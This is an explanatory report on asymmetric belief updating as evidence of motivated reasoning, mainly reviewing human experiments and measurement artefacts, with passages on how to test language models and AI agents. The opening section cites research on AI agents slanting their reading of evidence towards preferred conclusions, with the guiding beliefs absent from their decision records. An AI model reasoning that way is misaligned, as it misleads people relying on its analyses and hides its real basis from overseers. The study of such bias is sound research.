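# Asymmetric updating as a measurable sign of motivated reasoning in AI systems

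## What is asymmetric updating, and why might it point to a motive?

Asymmetric updating means changing a belief more in response to evidence in one direction than to equally strong evidence in the other. For example, an investor updates asymmetrically if a good earnings report greatly raises their opinion of a company but an equally informative bad one barely lowers it. Psychologists and economists study this pattern because it may be a sign of motivated reasoning, which means handling evidence to favour a preferred conclusion, and not only to be accurate.

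Researchers now run the same kind of test on language models, the programs behind chatbots, and on AI agents, which are language models that can also run code, open files and carry out tasks in many steps. This matters because people give these systems work in which a slanted reading of the data does harm. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gives the examples of clinical research, election administration and geopolitical assessment. Yang also points out that the beliefs guiding an agent's choices rarely appear in the record of its decision.

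### How far should evidence move a belief?

To call a response too weak, one has to know how strong it should have been. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, supplies the answer. It starts from the prior, the probability that a reasoner gives to a claim before a piece of evidence arrives, and yields the posterior, the probability afterwards. The evidence enters through its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

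posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

Evidence for the claim has a likelihood ratio above 1 and raises the log-odds, while evidence against it has a ratio below 1 and lowers them. Ratios of 2 and ½ therefore move a Bayesian's log-odds equally far in opposite directions, whatever her prior, but the changes in probability can differ. From a prior of 90%, a ratio of 2 raises the probability by 4.7 points and a ratio of ½ lowers it by 8.2 points, although both change the log-odds by 0.69.

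In an invented example, a woman has taken an intelligence test and hopes she scored in the top half. Her prior is 50%, or zero in log-odds. A computer then gives her a hint that is right two times in three, whether it is good news or bad. Good news has a likelihood ratio of 2 and bad news a ratio of ½, so a Bayesian would move to 66.7% or 33.3%. She would move to 66.7% after good news but only to 42% after bad news. Her log-odds would shift by 0.69 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, where Bayes' rule requires a shift of 0.69 in both. Her response weight is the observed shift divided by the required shift, which is 1 for welcome evidence and about 0.47 for unwelcome evidence.

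A single pair of answers proves little, because people and models both answer noisily. Experimenters collect many updates and fit a regression, of a type that economists trace to work by Grether in 1980:

posterior log-odds = d × prior log-odds + W × log likelihood ratio (if the evidence is welcome) + U × log likelihood ratio (if it is unwelcome) + error

For a Bayesian, d, W and U all equal 1. A reasoner who favours welcome evidence has W greater than U. Leaving out d, the weight on the prior, can make a reasoner look asymmetric when he gives both kinds of evidence equal weight. For example, suppose a man starts at 80% for the conclusion he prefers and gives all evidence its full weight, but carries over only four fifths of his prior log-odds each time he updates. This partial forgetting, which economists call base-rate neglect, pulls him towards 50% whichever kind of evidence he receives.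 An analyst who assumes that d is 1 would estimate his response weights as 0.6 for welcome evidence and 1.4 for unwelcome evidence, which would make him look like a pessimist.

A motive can also be written into the equation as a separate term, as Thaler (2022) does in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*. The term acts like one extra signal in favour of what the reasoner wants to believe. This version also fits the invented test-taker, since a weight of 0.73 on all evidence plus a constant push of 0.19 towards the top half produces the same 66.7% and 42%. The two versions make different predictions only when the strength of the hints varies. A constant push would raise her confidence even after a worthless hint, while unequal response weights would not. Economists therefore treat such parameters as "as-if" descriptions. They summarise how far someone departs from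 Bayes' rule, as Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026) stresses in *Belief Bias Identification*, but don't establish what goes on in the person's head.

### From a lopsided response to a motive

The vocabulary of motives in this field comes largely from the social psychologist Ziva Kunda. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), she used "motivation" to mean any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and distinguished two kinds. An accuracy goal is the aim of reaching the true conclusion, whatever it may be, and a directional goal is the aim of reaching a particular conclusion. She argued that both goals influence which memories, rules and strategies people use to think about a problem. People with an accuracy goal choose those that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal choose those most likely to give the answer they want.

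Experimenters can strengthen an accuracy goal without making any one answer more attractive. For instance, telling subjects that they will have to justify their judgements to others gives them more reason to avoid mistakes. In studies that Kunda reviewed, subjects given such instructions relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes.

In her account, people who want to reach a conclusion still try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they give the conclusion up when they cannot. Someone who hopes to do well at university may recall more past successes than failures and feel that they have weighed the matter fairly. So a directional goal should usually produce a discount on unwelcome evidence, such as the 0.47 above, and only rarely complete disregard.

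A person can care strongly about being right and also care strongly about a certain answer being right. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the field, treats these as two separate goals, while some researchers see them as opposite ends of one scale. Most researchers use "motivated reasoning" only for cases where the directional goal dominates, and this report does the same.

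Suppose a reasoner receives welcome and unwelcome evidence of equal strength. A reasoner that aimed only at the truth would change its belief by the same amount, in log-odds, in response to each. If it moves further on the welcome evidence, something other than accuracy must explain the difference, and the obvious candidate is the preference that makes the evidence welcome. Economists use this reasoning in experiments on good and bad news. The experiments test whether the affective content of information (how it makes people feel) influences what they do with it, as Barron puts it in *Belief updating*.

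The argument depends on several unstated assumptions. One is that the reasoner judges the evidence to be as strong as the experimenter does. If the test-taker suspects that the computer is harsher than described in its instructions, she has good reason to discount bad hints. Another is that the experimenter knows her prior, which is seldom true outside simple games with stated odds. Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s raised a version of this objection to the whole literature, arguing that people might reach flattering conclusions simply because their existing beliefs made those conclusions more plausible.

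The argument also requires that the reasoner prefers the conclusion labelled "welcome", and that reported probabilities track the underlying belief equally well whether it moves toward that conclusion or away from it. It is fairly safe to assume that a person who has just taken an intelligence test prefers a high score, but when the reasoner is a language model, the experimenter often just stipulates which conclusion it prefers.

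The last assumption is that accuracy and motive are the only possible explanations. They may not be, since a reasoner can aim at the truth and still err more in one direction than the other. Kunda describes an experiment in which subjects who expected to justify their predictions reasoned in more complex ways and, as a result, let irrelevant information sway them more. Through some accident of its training text, a language model might respond more strongly to sentences about increases than to sentences about decreases, without any motive. A neutral control, which repeats the updating task with a conclusion that nobody has reason to prefer, helps distinguish such biases from motivated ones. Möbius and colleagues, in *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022), ran one alongside their experiments on people's beliefs about their own ability, and found much weaker biases when no one's ego was at stake.

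### Patterns that look alike

People often use the word "bias" for three different patterns. One is a bias in the level of belief. Suppose the test-taker had begun at 80% with no grounds for it. A favorable hint would take her to 88.9% and an unfavorable one to 66.7%. She would be too confident either way, yet both response weights would equal 1, because she updated correctly from an inflated starting belief. A finding that people, or models, are too optimistic therefore doesn't by itself show how they treat new evidence.

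Researchers who study motivated reasoning are interested in one kind of asymmetry, a bias towards welcome evidence. It is easy to mistake for entrenchment, which psychologists usually discuss under the heading of confirmation bias. Entrenchment is a tendency to move further towards whatever one already believes, whether or not that belief is welcome. For example, a hypochondriac may be 80% sure that he has a serious disease and strongly hope that he does not. A clear scan is welcome but contradicts his prior. He will give the scan too much weight if he favours welcome evidence, but if he is entrenched, he will dismiss it and read too much into the next ambiguous symptom.

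General under-reaction is also different from asymmetry. A reasoner who moves half as far as Bayes' rule requires on all evidence under-reacts, but does so symmetrically. Möbius and colleagues found under-reaction and asymmetry in the same subjects and treated them as separate biases. The table below gives the response weights of four invented reasoners, each showing a single pattern.

| Pattern | Welcome, fits the prior | Welcome, contradicts the prior | Unwelcome, fits the prior | Unwelcome, contradicts the prior |
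|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in the level of belief | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bias towards welcome evidence | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entrenchment | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| General under-reaction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Most people believe roughly what they would like to believe about themselves and their politics, so experiments on these topics mainly fill the outer two columns of numbers, where a bias towards welcome evidence and entrenchment give identical results. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs to fill the middle columns with results from reasoners who believe things they would rather not believe.

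Gonzalez-Fernandez addresses the same confusion with a statistical model that has separate weights for good news, bad news and the prior, plus a term for how closely the evidence agrees with the prior. Subjects watched balls drawn from an urn and reported their beliefs about its contents as a full distribution, which gives more information than a single number. When the model included only over-reaction to evidence and neglect of the prior, the subjects as a group appeared to show both. Once it included the other biases too, the over-reaction disappeared. An analyst who leaves one bias out of a model may well mistake its effects for those of another.

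The literature does not always keep these distinctions. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025) classes confirmation bias as a type of motivated reasoning, on the view that a person may want to avoid the mental effort and loss of social standing that come with changing their mind. Yang defines motivated reasoning as the selective search for, or use of, evidence that favors a conclusion the agent's prior supports. Both definitions would count the entrenched hypochondriac as a motivated reasoner, even though he dreads the conclusion he protects.

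### What counts as a belief in a language model?

Calculating response weights requires a prior and a posterior, but whether language models have beliefs at all is disputed. Researchers can run the tests without settling this if they specify what they are measuring. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, uses the simplest definition, treating a model's "belief" as the probability it gives when asked, without assuming that the number corresponds to anything inside the model.

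A model's degree of belief can be measured in two ways, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses both. For models that answer immediately, the experimenters ask a yes-or-no question and take the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word, rescaled to sum to 1. For models that reason at length before answering, they ask the model to state a probability in its answer.

With either kind of number, a researcher can compare the update that Bayes' rule requires with the one the model makes. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that the correlation between the two rises with model size and general ability across five model families. That is encouraging for using Bayes' rule as a standard, but a correlation can't replace response weights, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation.

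A choice can also reveal a belief. If a doctor puts the chance of a disease at 5% but orders surgery anyway, we have reason to doubt that the doctor believes the 5%. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected all the relevant information the model had picked up, also knowing its decision would not help predict who was really ill. The decisions did help, so the stated probabilities left out a little of that information, though the gap was small for the strongest models.

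Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked a range of models 16 different questions about each case, with 500 cases in each of three domains: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case could predict all of a model's answers about that case. The number predicted the answers of highly capable models well, and these models' stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of it. The fit was much poorer for weaker models, so a small asymmetry in their stated probabilities is harder to interpret.

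Smolin and Wilder also found that the hidden number shifts as a model reasons through a case. If an experimenter takes the prior from a quick answer and the posterior from a long deliberation, some of the change between them may come from the deliberation rather than the evidence. Their work doesn't settle whether the belief belongs to the underlying model, a single running conversation, or a persona, meaning a character or identity the model is prompted to adopt.

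An agent's final report is the natural place to look for its conclusions. Each of Yang's agents ended its analysis with a yes-or-no conclusion, an estimate and a confidence score. Yang had measured the priors separately, by repeatedly asking each agent which of two propositions it considered more likely. These comparisons rank an agent's beliefs but do not show how probable it considers each one, so they cannot supply the prior log-odds needed to calculate a response weight. Yang instead gave the agents identical data, with the exposure labelled as alcohol in some runs and as a vaccine in others, and compared how often they concluded "yes".

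## Do people accept good news more readily than bad?

People sometimes accept good news more readily than bad, most reliably when the news is about something personal, such as their looks, their abilities or their chance of falling ill. Experiments on other kinds of news have often found no such asymmetry. This research matters for tests on language models because it is the source of most of their methods and of the expectation that models will show an asymmetry too.

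### The first experiments

Much of the later work builds on two designs from 2011, one from economics and one from psychology. In the economics study, *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) examined how people process objective information about their own intelligence and beauty. A subject's rank could take ten values, and each signal about it was either good or bad news. To see what Bayes' rule requires in such a task, suppose a signal tells a woman whether she ranks above or below one randomly chosen other member of her group of ten. The person ranked first is above all nine others, the second is above eight, and the last is above nobody. If she starts with no idea of her rank, learning that she ranks above the other person should raise her probability of being in the top half from 50% to 78%, and learning that she ranks below should lower it to 22%.

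Eil and Rao found that subjects who received good news followed Bayes' rule fairly closely. When subjects received bad news, their updates did not track the strength of the signals and were far less predictable. They also became averse to learning more. So bad news seems to have made people erratic as well as reluctant, and an average can hide how erratic they were. If half of a group accepts a bad signal in full and the other half ignores it, the average response weight is 0.5, although nobody has that weight.

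Two features of the design make a motive more plausible. As a control, the experimenters repeated the task with a number that meant nothing to the subjects, and found that the direction of the signal made no difference. They also varied separately whether a signal was welcome and whether it agreed with the subject's prior, so they could distinguish a bias towards welcome evidence from entrenchment. Agreement with the prior had no effect by itself. However, Barron points out that the asymmetry appeared for beauty but not for intelligence.

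*Managing Self-Confidence*, by Möbius and colleagues, reports simpler experiments on beliefs about ability, with two possible states and signals that pointed to one or the other. Subjects gave substantially more weight to positive feedback than to negative. The data were noisy, as they usually are in this field, and about a quarter of the subjects moved in the wrong direction at least once in four updates. Even so, the updates kept enough of the structure of Bayes' rule for Möbius and colleagues to model subjects as choosing how to update in pursuit of a goal. In that model, asymmetry and general under-reaction complement each other, which could explain why the same people show both.

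Psychologists mostly use a different task. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) gave it to 19 people in a brain scanner. Participants read the name of an unpleasant event, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease, and estimated how likely it was to happen to them. They then saw the average probability for someone living in the same environment. After doing this for 80 events, they estimated all of them again in a second session.

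The average risk is good news if it is lower than a person's first estimate and bad news if it is higher. For example, someone who puts her risk of cancer at 40% gets good news when she learns that the average is 30%. If she then revises her estimate to 31%, she has moved nine of the ten points toward the average. For someone who began at 10%, the same average is bad news. If he revises his estimate to 14%, he has moved only four of the twenty points.

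Fifteen of the 19 participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. Sharot and colleagues also compared the size of each change with the size of the original error. An extra ten points of error went with about 7.2 extra points of change when the news was good, and with 3.3 when it was bad. This difference appeared in all 19 participants.

The participants remembered good and bad figures equally well, so selective memory does not explain the result. A habit of treating high and low percentages differently does not explain it either, because on half of the trials the question was how likely the event was *not* to happen. The asymmetry remained after statistical adjustment for how common the events were, and it appeared in two further studies without the scanner. The scans linked it to weaker tracking of bad news in a region of the right frontal lobe, especially in optimistic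 people, but this evidence is weak because there were only 19 participants.

The task's main weakness is that nobody knows how far a participant should move, because an average for people like her is not a signal with a known likelihood ratio. Her family history of a disease, for example, may give her good reason to stay above or below the average. The slopes of 0.72 and 0.33 are therefore not response weights. Critics have also argued that the task can produce an asymmetry by itself, but Garrett and Sharot (2017) reject this in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*.

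### Money, and the state of the world

If people distort good and bad news because of how it makes them feel, they should do so about equally for any subject they care about. Economists have tested this with news about things people want other than beauty and intelligence.

*Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2018) compared how people responded to information relevant to their self-image, information about how much money they would receive, and information with no value to them either way. Subjects updated asymmetrically and generally under-reacted in all three settings, with no difference between the neutral setting and the others. Barron counts this among the experiments in which people responded more strongly to *bad* news.

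Pessimism cannot explain the asymmetry in the neutral setting, where the fact in question was neither good nor bad. Without that setting, an analyst might have concluded that people are pessimists about their own abilities. Coutts traced the asymmetry partly to the order in which signals arrived, which he describes as a new variation of confirmation bias, and traced the under-reaction to occasions when people did not update at all. His subjects' final beliefs were still close to what Bayes' rule would give.

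Barron studied only news about money, in an experiment with 222 people in London and Berlin. In each of five rounds, a computer chose between an urn with five blue balls and three red and an urn with three blue and five red. Subjects knew the prior probability that it had chosen the mostly blue urn, which ranged from one in six to five in six across the rounds. They then saw five balls drawn with replacement. Before the first draw and after each one, they reported how likely they thought it was that the computer had chosen the mostly blue urn. A blue ball has a likelihood ratio of 5/3 in favour of that urn, and a red ball has a ratio of 3/5.

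For two of the three groups, the mostly blue urn was worth £10 and the other 10p, so a blue ball was good news. For the third group, both urns were worth 10p. Because Barron set the priors, the experiment included many people who hoped for an urn they had reason to think unlikely. Such cases are rare in studies of self-image.

Subjects were also paid for accurate reports, which could make their beliefs look more pessimistic than they were. A cautious person whose £10 depended on the urn being blue could insure herself by understating that probability. If the urn was red, she would lose the £10 but collect more for accuracy. To measure this distortion, Barron had the same people report on events whose probabilities they knew, under the same payments, and used the results to correct their other reports. Barron also described the payments differently to the two £10 groups, making the chance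 to insure less obvious to one of them.

The response weights from the preferred analysis, after this correction, were as follows:

| Group | Weight on blue balls | Weight on red balls |
|---|---|---|
| Both urns worth 10p | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| Blue urn worth £10, payments shown combined | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Blue urn worth £10, payments shown separately | 1.14 | 1.11 |

None of the differences between blue and red was statistically significant. Most individual differences were close to zero, so the averages weren't the result of a large group of optimists and a large group of pessimists cancelling out. Each weight had a standard error of about 0.11, so the experiment could have missed a slight asymmetry, but it would have detected one as large as the invented test-taker's. Coutts raised the stakes to as much as $80 and found no effect of stake size, which is evidence against the objection that £10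 is too little to care about.

Thaler studied news that affects people emotionally without being about them, using a design that does not require the experimenter to know anyone's prior. In one question, subjects estimated the percentage of children with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, who survive at least five years. Each subject gave a guess that she thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. She then read a message that the true answer was higher than her guess, or one that it was lower. The message was equally likely to come from a source that was always right or from one that was always wrong, and she had to judge which.

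She thought both directions were equally likely, so she shouldn't infer anything about the source from the message's direction. A Bayesian would answer 50% in either case. If she trusts the message more when it reports that more children survive, the evidence can't explain the difference.

In Thaler's study of over 1,500 subjects and 5,500 judgements, people rated good news 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news. The standard error was 0.7 points, which rules out an effect of more than about 1.2 points in favour of good news. The topics included leukemia, infant mortality, global poverty and deaths in armed conflict, so the subjects were very unlikely to be indifferent.

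The same method did find effects elsewhere, which makes it less likely that the experiment found nothing here because it was insensitive. Subjects rated news that favoured their political party 5.3 percentage points more likely to be true than news that did not. For news that they had outperformed expectations on a task, the gap was 8.5 points. If ratings centred on 50%, a gap of 8.5 points corresponds to a constant push of about 0.17 in log-odds towards the flattering answer. This bias is modest, about a quarter of the shift that one of the test-taker's hints should produce.

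### How much the setting changes the result

Research using the task of Sharot and colleagues also suggests that it matters whether a belief is about oneself or the world. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk and Population Base Rates?*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) asked people about risks in the general population. Updating again looked asymmetric, but the participants' priors could explain the asymmetry. The asymmetry in beliefs about their own risks remained under several definitions of good news.

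Climate change falls somewhere between the two, since it threatens everyone, including the person answering. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change longitudinally predicts low pro-environmental behaviour*, Kube, Huhn and Menzel (2025) gave Germans 20 scenarios of climate damage. Participants estimated how likely each was, saw the current scientific projection and estimated again. In a first study of 109 people, 43.1% changed their estimates more after good news and 48.2% changed them more after bad, a difference that could easily be chance. In a second study of 604 people, 47.2% changed their estimates more after good news and 32.7% changed them more after bad, while the rest responded equally to both. The average difference in the second study was statistically significant but small, at 0.16 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

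Kube and colleagues attribute the contrast to sample size, arguing that only a large study can detect such a small effect. This is not fully convincing, because the first study's estimate was in the opposite direction. The 95% confidence intervals for d, −0.31 to 0.06 in the first study and 0.08 to 0.24 in the second, do not overlap. The number of trials may partly explain the difference. The second study measured the bias in only the first ten scenarios, to keep it separate from videos shown afterwards, and the bias shrank in the remaining ten, whichever video people had watched. The first study used all 20. If people become more even-handed with practice, a longer test will show less asymmetry than a shorter one.

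People who favoured good news about the climate reported slightly fewer environmentally friendly actions four weeks later, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial reports. But this bias explained only about one additional percentage point of the variation in reported actions.

Similar people may also update differently at different times. In France, 123 people did a version of the personal-risk task between 2019 and 2022. The 58 who took part before the COVID-19 outbreak or after the state of emergency showed the usual preference for good news, while the 65 who took part during the pandemic did not. The pandemic group was less responsive to good news, but no more responsive to bad news. The pattern was similar among 28 people who did the task both before and during the pandemic. It is hard to say exactly what changed, because people in the pandemic also started from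 different estimates. They overestimated their risks less often but by more, and in this task the average is good news when a person has overestimated their risk.

Whether people expect to learn the truth soon also seems to matter. In a laboratory experiment by Drobner, part of the dissertation *The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence*, participants received information about their own rank. They updated optimistically if they did not expect to find out their true rank soon, and neutrally if they did. People gain less from a flattering belief if they will soon have to give it up. Differences in what subjects expect could also explain some of the disagreement between experiments, since experimenters do not always tell them whether they will learn the answer.

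### A bias that stops short of the belief

All of these tests measure the motive's effect on the final belief, but the motive may instead act on an earlier step, such as judging how much independent evidence there is. In *Motivated Mislearning*, Bolte and Fan (2022) examined this step directly. Their subjects took a short intelligence test and estimated the probability that they had scored in the top half. A computer then generated two independent reports on whether they had, each with a two-thirds chance of being correct. One computer player, Ann, passed on the first report. Another, Bob, passed on either the first or the second report, with equal probability, and did not reveal which.

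If Ann and Bob disagree, their reports must be different, but if they agree, Bob may just be repeating Ann. When they agree, a subject who initially saw a 50% chance that she did well should conclude that there is a 36% chance that Bob's report is new. For any other prior, that chance is between 25% and 40%. Two separate reports that agree have a joint likelihood ratio of 4, while one report heard twice has a ratio of only 2. If the subject cannot tell which she has, the correct ratio is 2.5. Someone who wants to believe that she did well can therefore treat good news as stronger evidence than it is by persuading herself that it came from two sources.

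People did this to a small degree in Bolte and Fan's experiment. Among the 444 subjects who heard the same thing twice, those who received two flattering signals thought the second was about 4 percentage points more likely to be new than those who received two unflattering ones did, after adjustment for the Bayesian answer and test performance (p = 0.036). When Bolte and Fan asked for a simple guess instead of a probability, they found no such difference. The asymmetry in probabilities was absent in a control group of 454 people who received the same kind of signals about a ball drawn from a set of 20, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

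The bias had little effect on people's beliefs about their scores. The response weights were 0.641 for two good signals and 0.621 for two bad ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.802). Bolte and Fan calculated that even a 5-point error about whether a signal is new would change the weight on good news by no more than 0.03, a change too small for their sample to detect. The same error might add up to a larger effect when many sources overlap, as when several newspapers repeat one press release.

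### Which conditions matter, and what this means for models

Barron compared the economic experiments available by 2020. Three found a stronger response to good news, three found a stronger response to bad news, and five, including Barron's own, found no asymmetry due to preferences. Psychologists were much closer to agreeing that people respond more strongly to good news. Barron checked several possible explanations for the mixed economic results, including the number of possible states, the typical prior, whether subjects received a prior or formed their own, and the size of the stakes. None of these cleanly separated the three groups of results. Even the experiments on people's beliefs about themselves have produced conflicting results.

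The best available account is that people interpret evidence in favour of beliefs that serve a purpose for them. Thaler argues that a belief may protect someone's self-image, express a political identity, help to persuade others or encourage useful behaviour. A belief that more children survive leukemia is pleasant but does none of these things for the person holding it. Thaler also surveyed 470 other people, most of whom expected good news about the world to make people happier but not to distort their reasoning. This account fits the contrast between news about oneself and news about the world, but it fits less well with Coutts, who found no special treatment of news about the self. Drobner's result suggests that pleasure still plays some part, since people gave up the flattering belief when they would have little time to enjoy it.

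A real prize of £10 did not make Barron's subjects update asymmetrically, and the survival of children did not make Thaler's subjects do so. People can therefore prefer an outcome without updating more strongly on evidence for it. If an experimenter tells a model that one outcome earns a bonus or would be wonderful for humanity, and the model still updates symmetrically on good and bad news about that outcome, this does not show that the model lacks preferences.

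Thaler's null result is informative because the same method detected a bias about party and performance. A test on models needs a similar check, because otherwise a null result might only mean that the test isn't sensitive enough. An experimenter could instruct a model to favour a conclusion and see whether the measured response weights show that bias.

A test should also allow for a difference in either direction, because several experiments found that people gave more weight to bad news than to good. It should compare that difference with the one in a neutral control, because Coutts found an asymmetry even when people had no reason to prefer one answer. A test can also usefully ask a model how reliable each source is, and whether two sources are independent, before asking for its conclusion, since a bias can distort how the model judges evidence without visibly changing its final belief.

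## When is a measured asymmetry only an artefact of the test?

A test can show an asymmetry in a reasoner that has none. This happens most easily when the test measures changes in percentage points or misclassifies news as good or bad. Psychologists have argued about both problems since 2016, mainly over the personal-risk task of Sharot and colleagues, in which people estimate their risk of some misfortune, see the average risk and estimate again. Language models create further problems because they round their answers, often give extreme ones and sometimes refuse to answer.

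### How an unbiased person can look optimistic

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that the apparent optimism in this task is a statistical artefact. They gave an illustration to the blogger Neuroskeptic, who reported it in *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* (2016). The task counts a fall in risk from 45% to 30% and a rise from 15% to 30% as equal changes of 15 points, but the fall cuts the risk by a third while the rise doubles it. In log-odds, the rise is larger, at 0.89 against 0.65.

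People who update by Bayes' rule can look biased when they know something about their own risk. Suppose two women each have a healthy habit that halves their odds of a disease. One thinks the average risk is 40%, so she puts her own at 25%. The other thinks the average is 20% and puts her own at 11.1%. Both then learn that the average is 30%, and Bayes' rule takes both to 17.6%. Each was wrong about the average by ten points, but the good news lowers one estimate by 7.4 points and the bad news raises the other by only 6.5, so together the women look slightly optimistic. If they instead had a habit that doubled their odds, the changes would be 11.0 points after good news and 12.8 after bad, and they would look pessimistic.

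The original task would also misclassify the news if the woman who started at 25% learned that the average is 30%. She expected the average to be 40%, so the news is good and she is right to lower her estimate. But because 30% is above her estimate of her own risk, the task would classify the news as bad and record her estimate as moving 7.4 points in the wrong direction.

Rare events create a further imbalance. Sharot and Garrett (2022), in *A guideline and cautionary Note*, give the example of a disease that affects 20% of people. One person might lower her estimate of her own risk from 50% to 28%, while another might raise his from 10% to 18%. Her news is good, because the risk is lower than she thought, and she moves almost three times as far as he does, even though he covers more of the distance to the true figure (8 points of 10, against her 22 of 30). If most of the events in a test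 are rare misfortunes, people will therefore seem to favour good news even when they respond no more strongly to it.

If this is the explanation, people should look pessimistic about rare *pleasant* events, because a downward revision then responds to bad news. Shah and colleagues reported this reversal and concluded that their five experiments gave no evidence of optimistic updating. They accepted that some people are optimistic in some situations, such as sports fans predicting results. They also warned that there was not yet a robust test of optimistic updating, and that each of their own methods of analysis had important weaknesses.

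### The reply and the neutral events

Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 with three tests, one of which addressed misclassified news. They could sort the news by whether the average risk was better or worse than participants had expected, because participants in two earlier studies had estimated the average risk as well as their own. The asymmetry remained, because the original method had misclassified only a few trials.

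Another test used the critics' own Bayesian standard. Under this standard, a person's updated odds should equal the odds of the true average multiplied by the ratio of the odds she gave for herself to the odds she gave for the average person. That ratio is one half for the two women above. The estimates of 32 participants departed further from this standard after bad news than after good. Garrett and Sharot also objected that Shah and colleagues had simulated Bayesians with unrealistic ratios, 93% of them below 1. The average ratio among real participants was 1.12, close to the value at which a Bayesian should show no bias.

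The mean ratio is a poor guide here, because ratios of 2 and ½ cancel out in log-odds but average 1.25. In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (Kuzmanovic and Rigoux, 2017), the mean ratio was about 1.55, although 56% of the individual ratios were below 1.

Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's experiment provides better evidence for a real asymmetry. They secretly altered the "average" risks so that participants' errors were almost the same size for good news (13.5 points) and bad news (13.9 points). Given the participants' stated beliefs, a Bayesian would have moved 11.0 points after good news and 12.0 after bad. The 27 participants moved 7.5 and 6.5 points. The scale should have made them look slightly pessimistic, but they looked optimistic. However, all 80 events were misfortunes, so good news always meant lowering a number. People who lower numbers more readily than they raise them would produce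 the same result.

Garrett and Sharot's remaining test concerned pleasant events, which can separate these explanations. The researchers simulated participants who made a random first estimate and then moved a random part of the way to the true figure. Shah and colleagues had used mostly uncommon events in two experiments. With those events, the simulated participants looked optimistic about unpleasant events and pessimistic about pleasant ones in all 1,000 runs. With events whose frequencies centred on 50%, only 5% of runs showed a significant difference, as expected by chance. *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events* (Marks and Baines, 2017) reports that in the critics' experiments, bad news about pleasant events differed from people's first estimates by 13.6 points on average, and good news by only 7.3.

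Garrett and Sharot then asked 142 people about everyday events with frequencies centred on 50%. For unpleasant events, participants moved their estimates 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad. For pleasant events, they moved them 8.7 and 7.8 points. Both differences were statistically significant, which counts against the idea that participants simply preferred lower numbers. Still, the difference was less than a quarter as large for pleasant events, so it may also be easier to lower an estimate than to raise one. This contrast between the two kinds of event was not significant after adjusting for the size of the errors and other factors.

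The critics next removed the motive altogether. In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) asked 300 people to estimate the likelihood of neutral events in three preregistered experiments. Participants changed their estimates more when they learned that an event was less likely than they had expected than when they learned that it was more likely. Optimism cannot explain this, since they had no reason to hope for either answer. The results also varied across samples and methods of analysis in ways that Burton and colleagues could not interpret.

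Garrett and Sharot (2023) reanalysed these data, along with a fourth experiment on 200 people, and ran a new study in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*. The reanalysis is less decisive than their title. They tabulate four measures. On one, the difference between the Bayesian update and the actual update, the asymmetry was significant in three of the four experiments and in the combined data (p = 0.001). The other three measures gave combined p-values of 0.06 or 0.07, which are weak grounds for denying an effect.

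The new study is more persuasive. It asked 100 people about 39 events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and analysed only the events that each person rated as neutral. The true frequencies ran from 10% to 70%, and participants could answer only between 3% and 77%, which left equal room at each end. None of the analyses found an asymmetry (p = 0.74 in the main one). However, the study was not preregistered, and a sample of 100 people could easily miss a small effect.

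The results of both neutral experiments may hold for their own designs, because Burton and colleagues used a different response scale and a different spread of frequencies. The two camps agree that an unbalanced version of the task can produce an asymmetry when there is no bias, but they disagree about how much of the earlier evidence came from unbalanced versions and about what happens with pleasant events. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, 2022), which Shah co-wrote, found that healthy people responded more to good news than to bad news about unpleasant events, and that people with depression did not. An asymmetry caused only by the scale should appear in both groups unless their first estimates differed, so this result favours a real asymmetry. The results for pleasant events were inconclusive.

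### Points, headroom and log-odds

Experimenters can avoid some of these difficulties by stating how reliable each piece of evidence is, but they still have to choose a scale for measuring updates. If a Bayesian gives a claim a probability of 10%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises her odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. Equally strong evidence against the claim lowers her odds to 1:27, a probability of 3.6%.

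A common correction divides each change by the headroom, which is the distance from the starting probability to the end of the scale in the direction of the update. A starting probability of 10% leaves 90 points of headroom for an upward update and 10 for a downward one. The table compares the measures.

| Measure | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Change in percentage points | 15.0 | 6.4 |
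| Change divided by headroom | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Change in log-odds | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Suppose the claim is that she has a disease. Measured in percentage points, she responds more than twice as strongly to bad news as to good news, so an analyst would call her a pessimist. If the analyst instead divides each change by the room her estimate had to move in that direction, her response to good news is almost four times as strong, and she looks like an optimist. She actually treats the evidence equally, which only log-odds show. At a starting probability of 90% the two false verdicts swap, and at 50% all three measures show equal responses.

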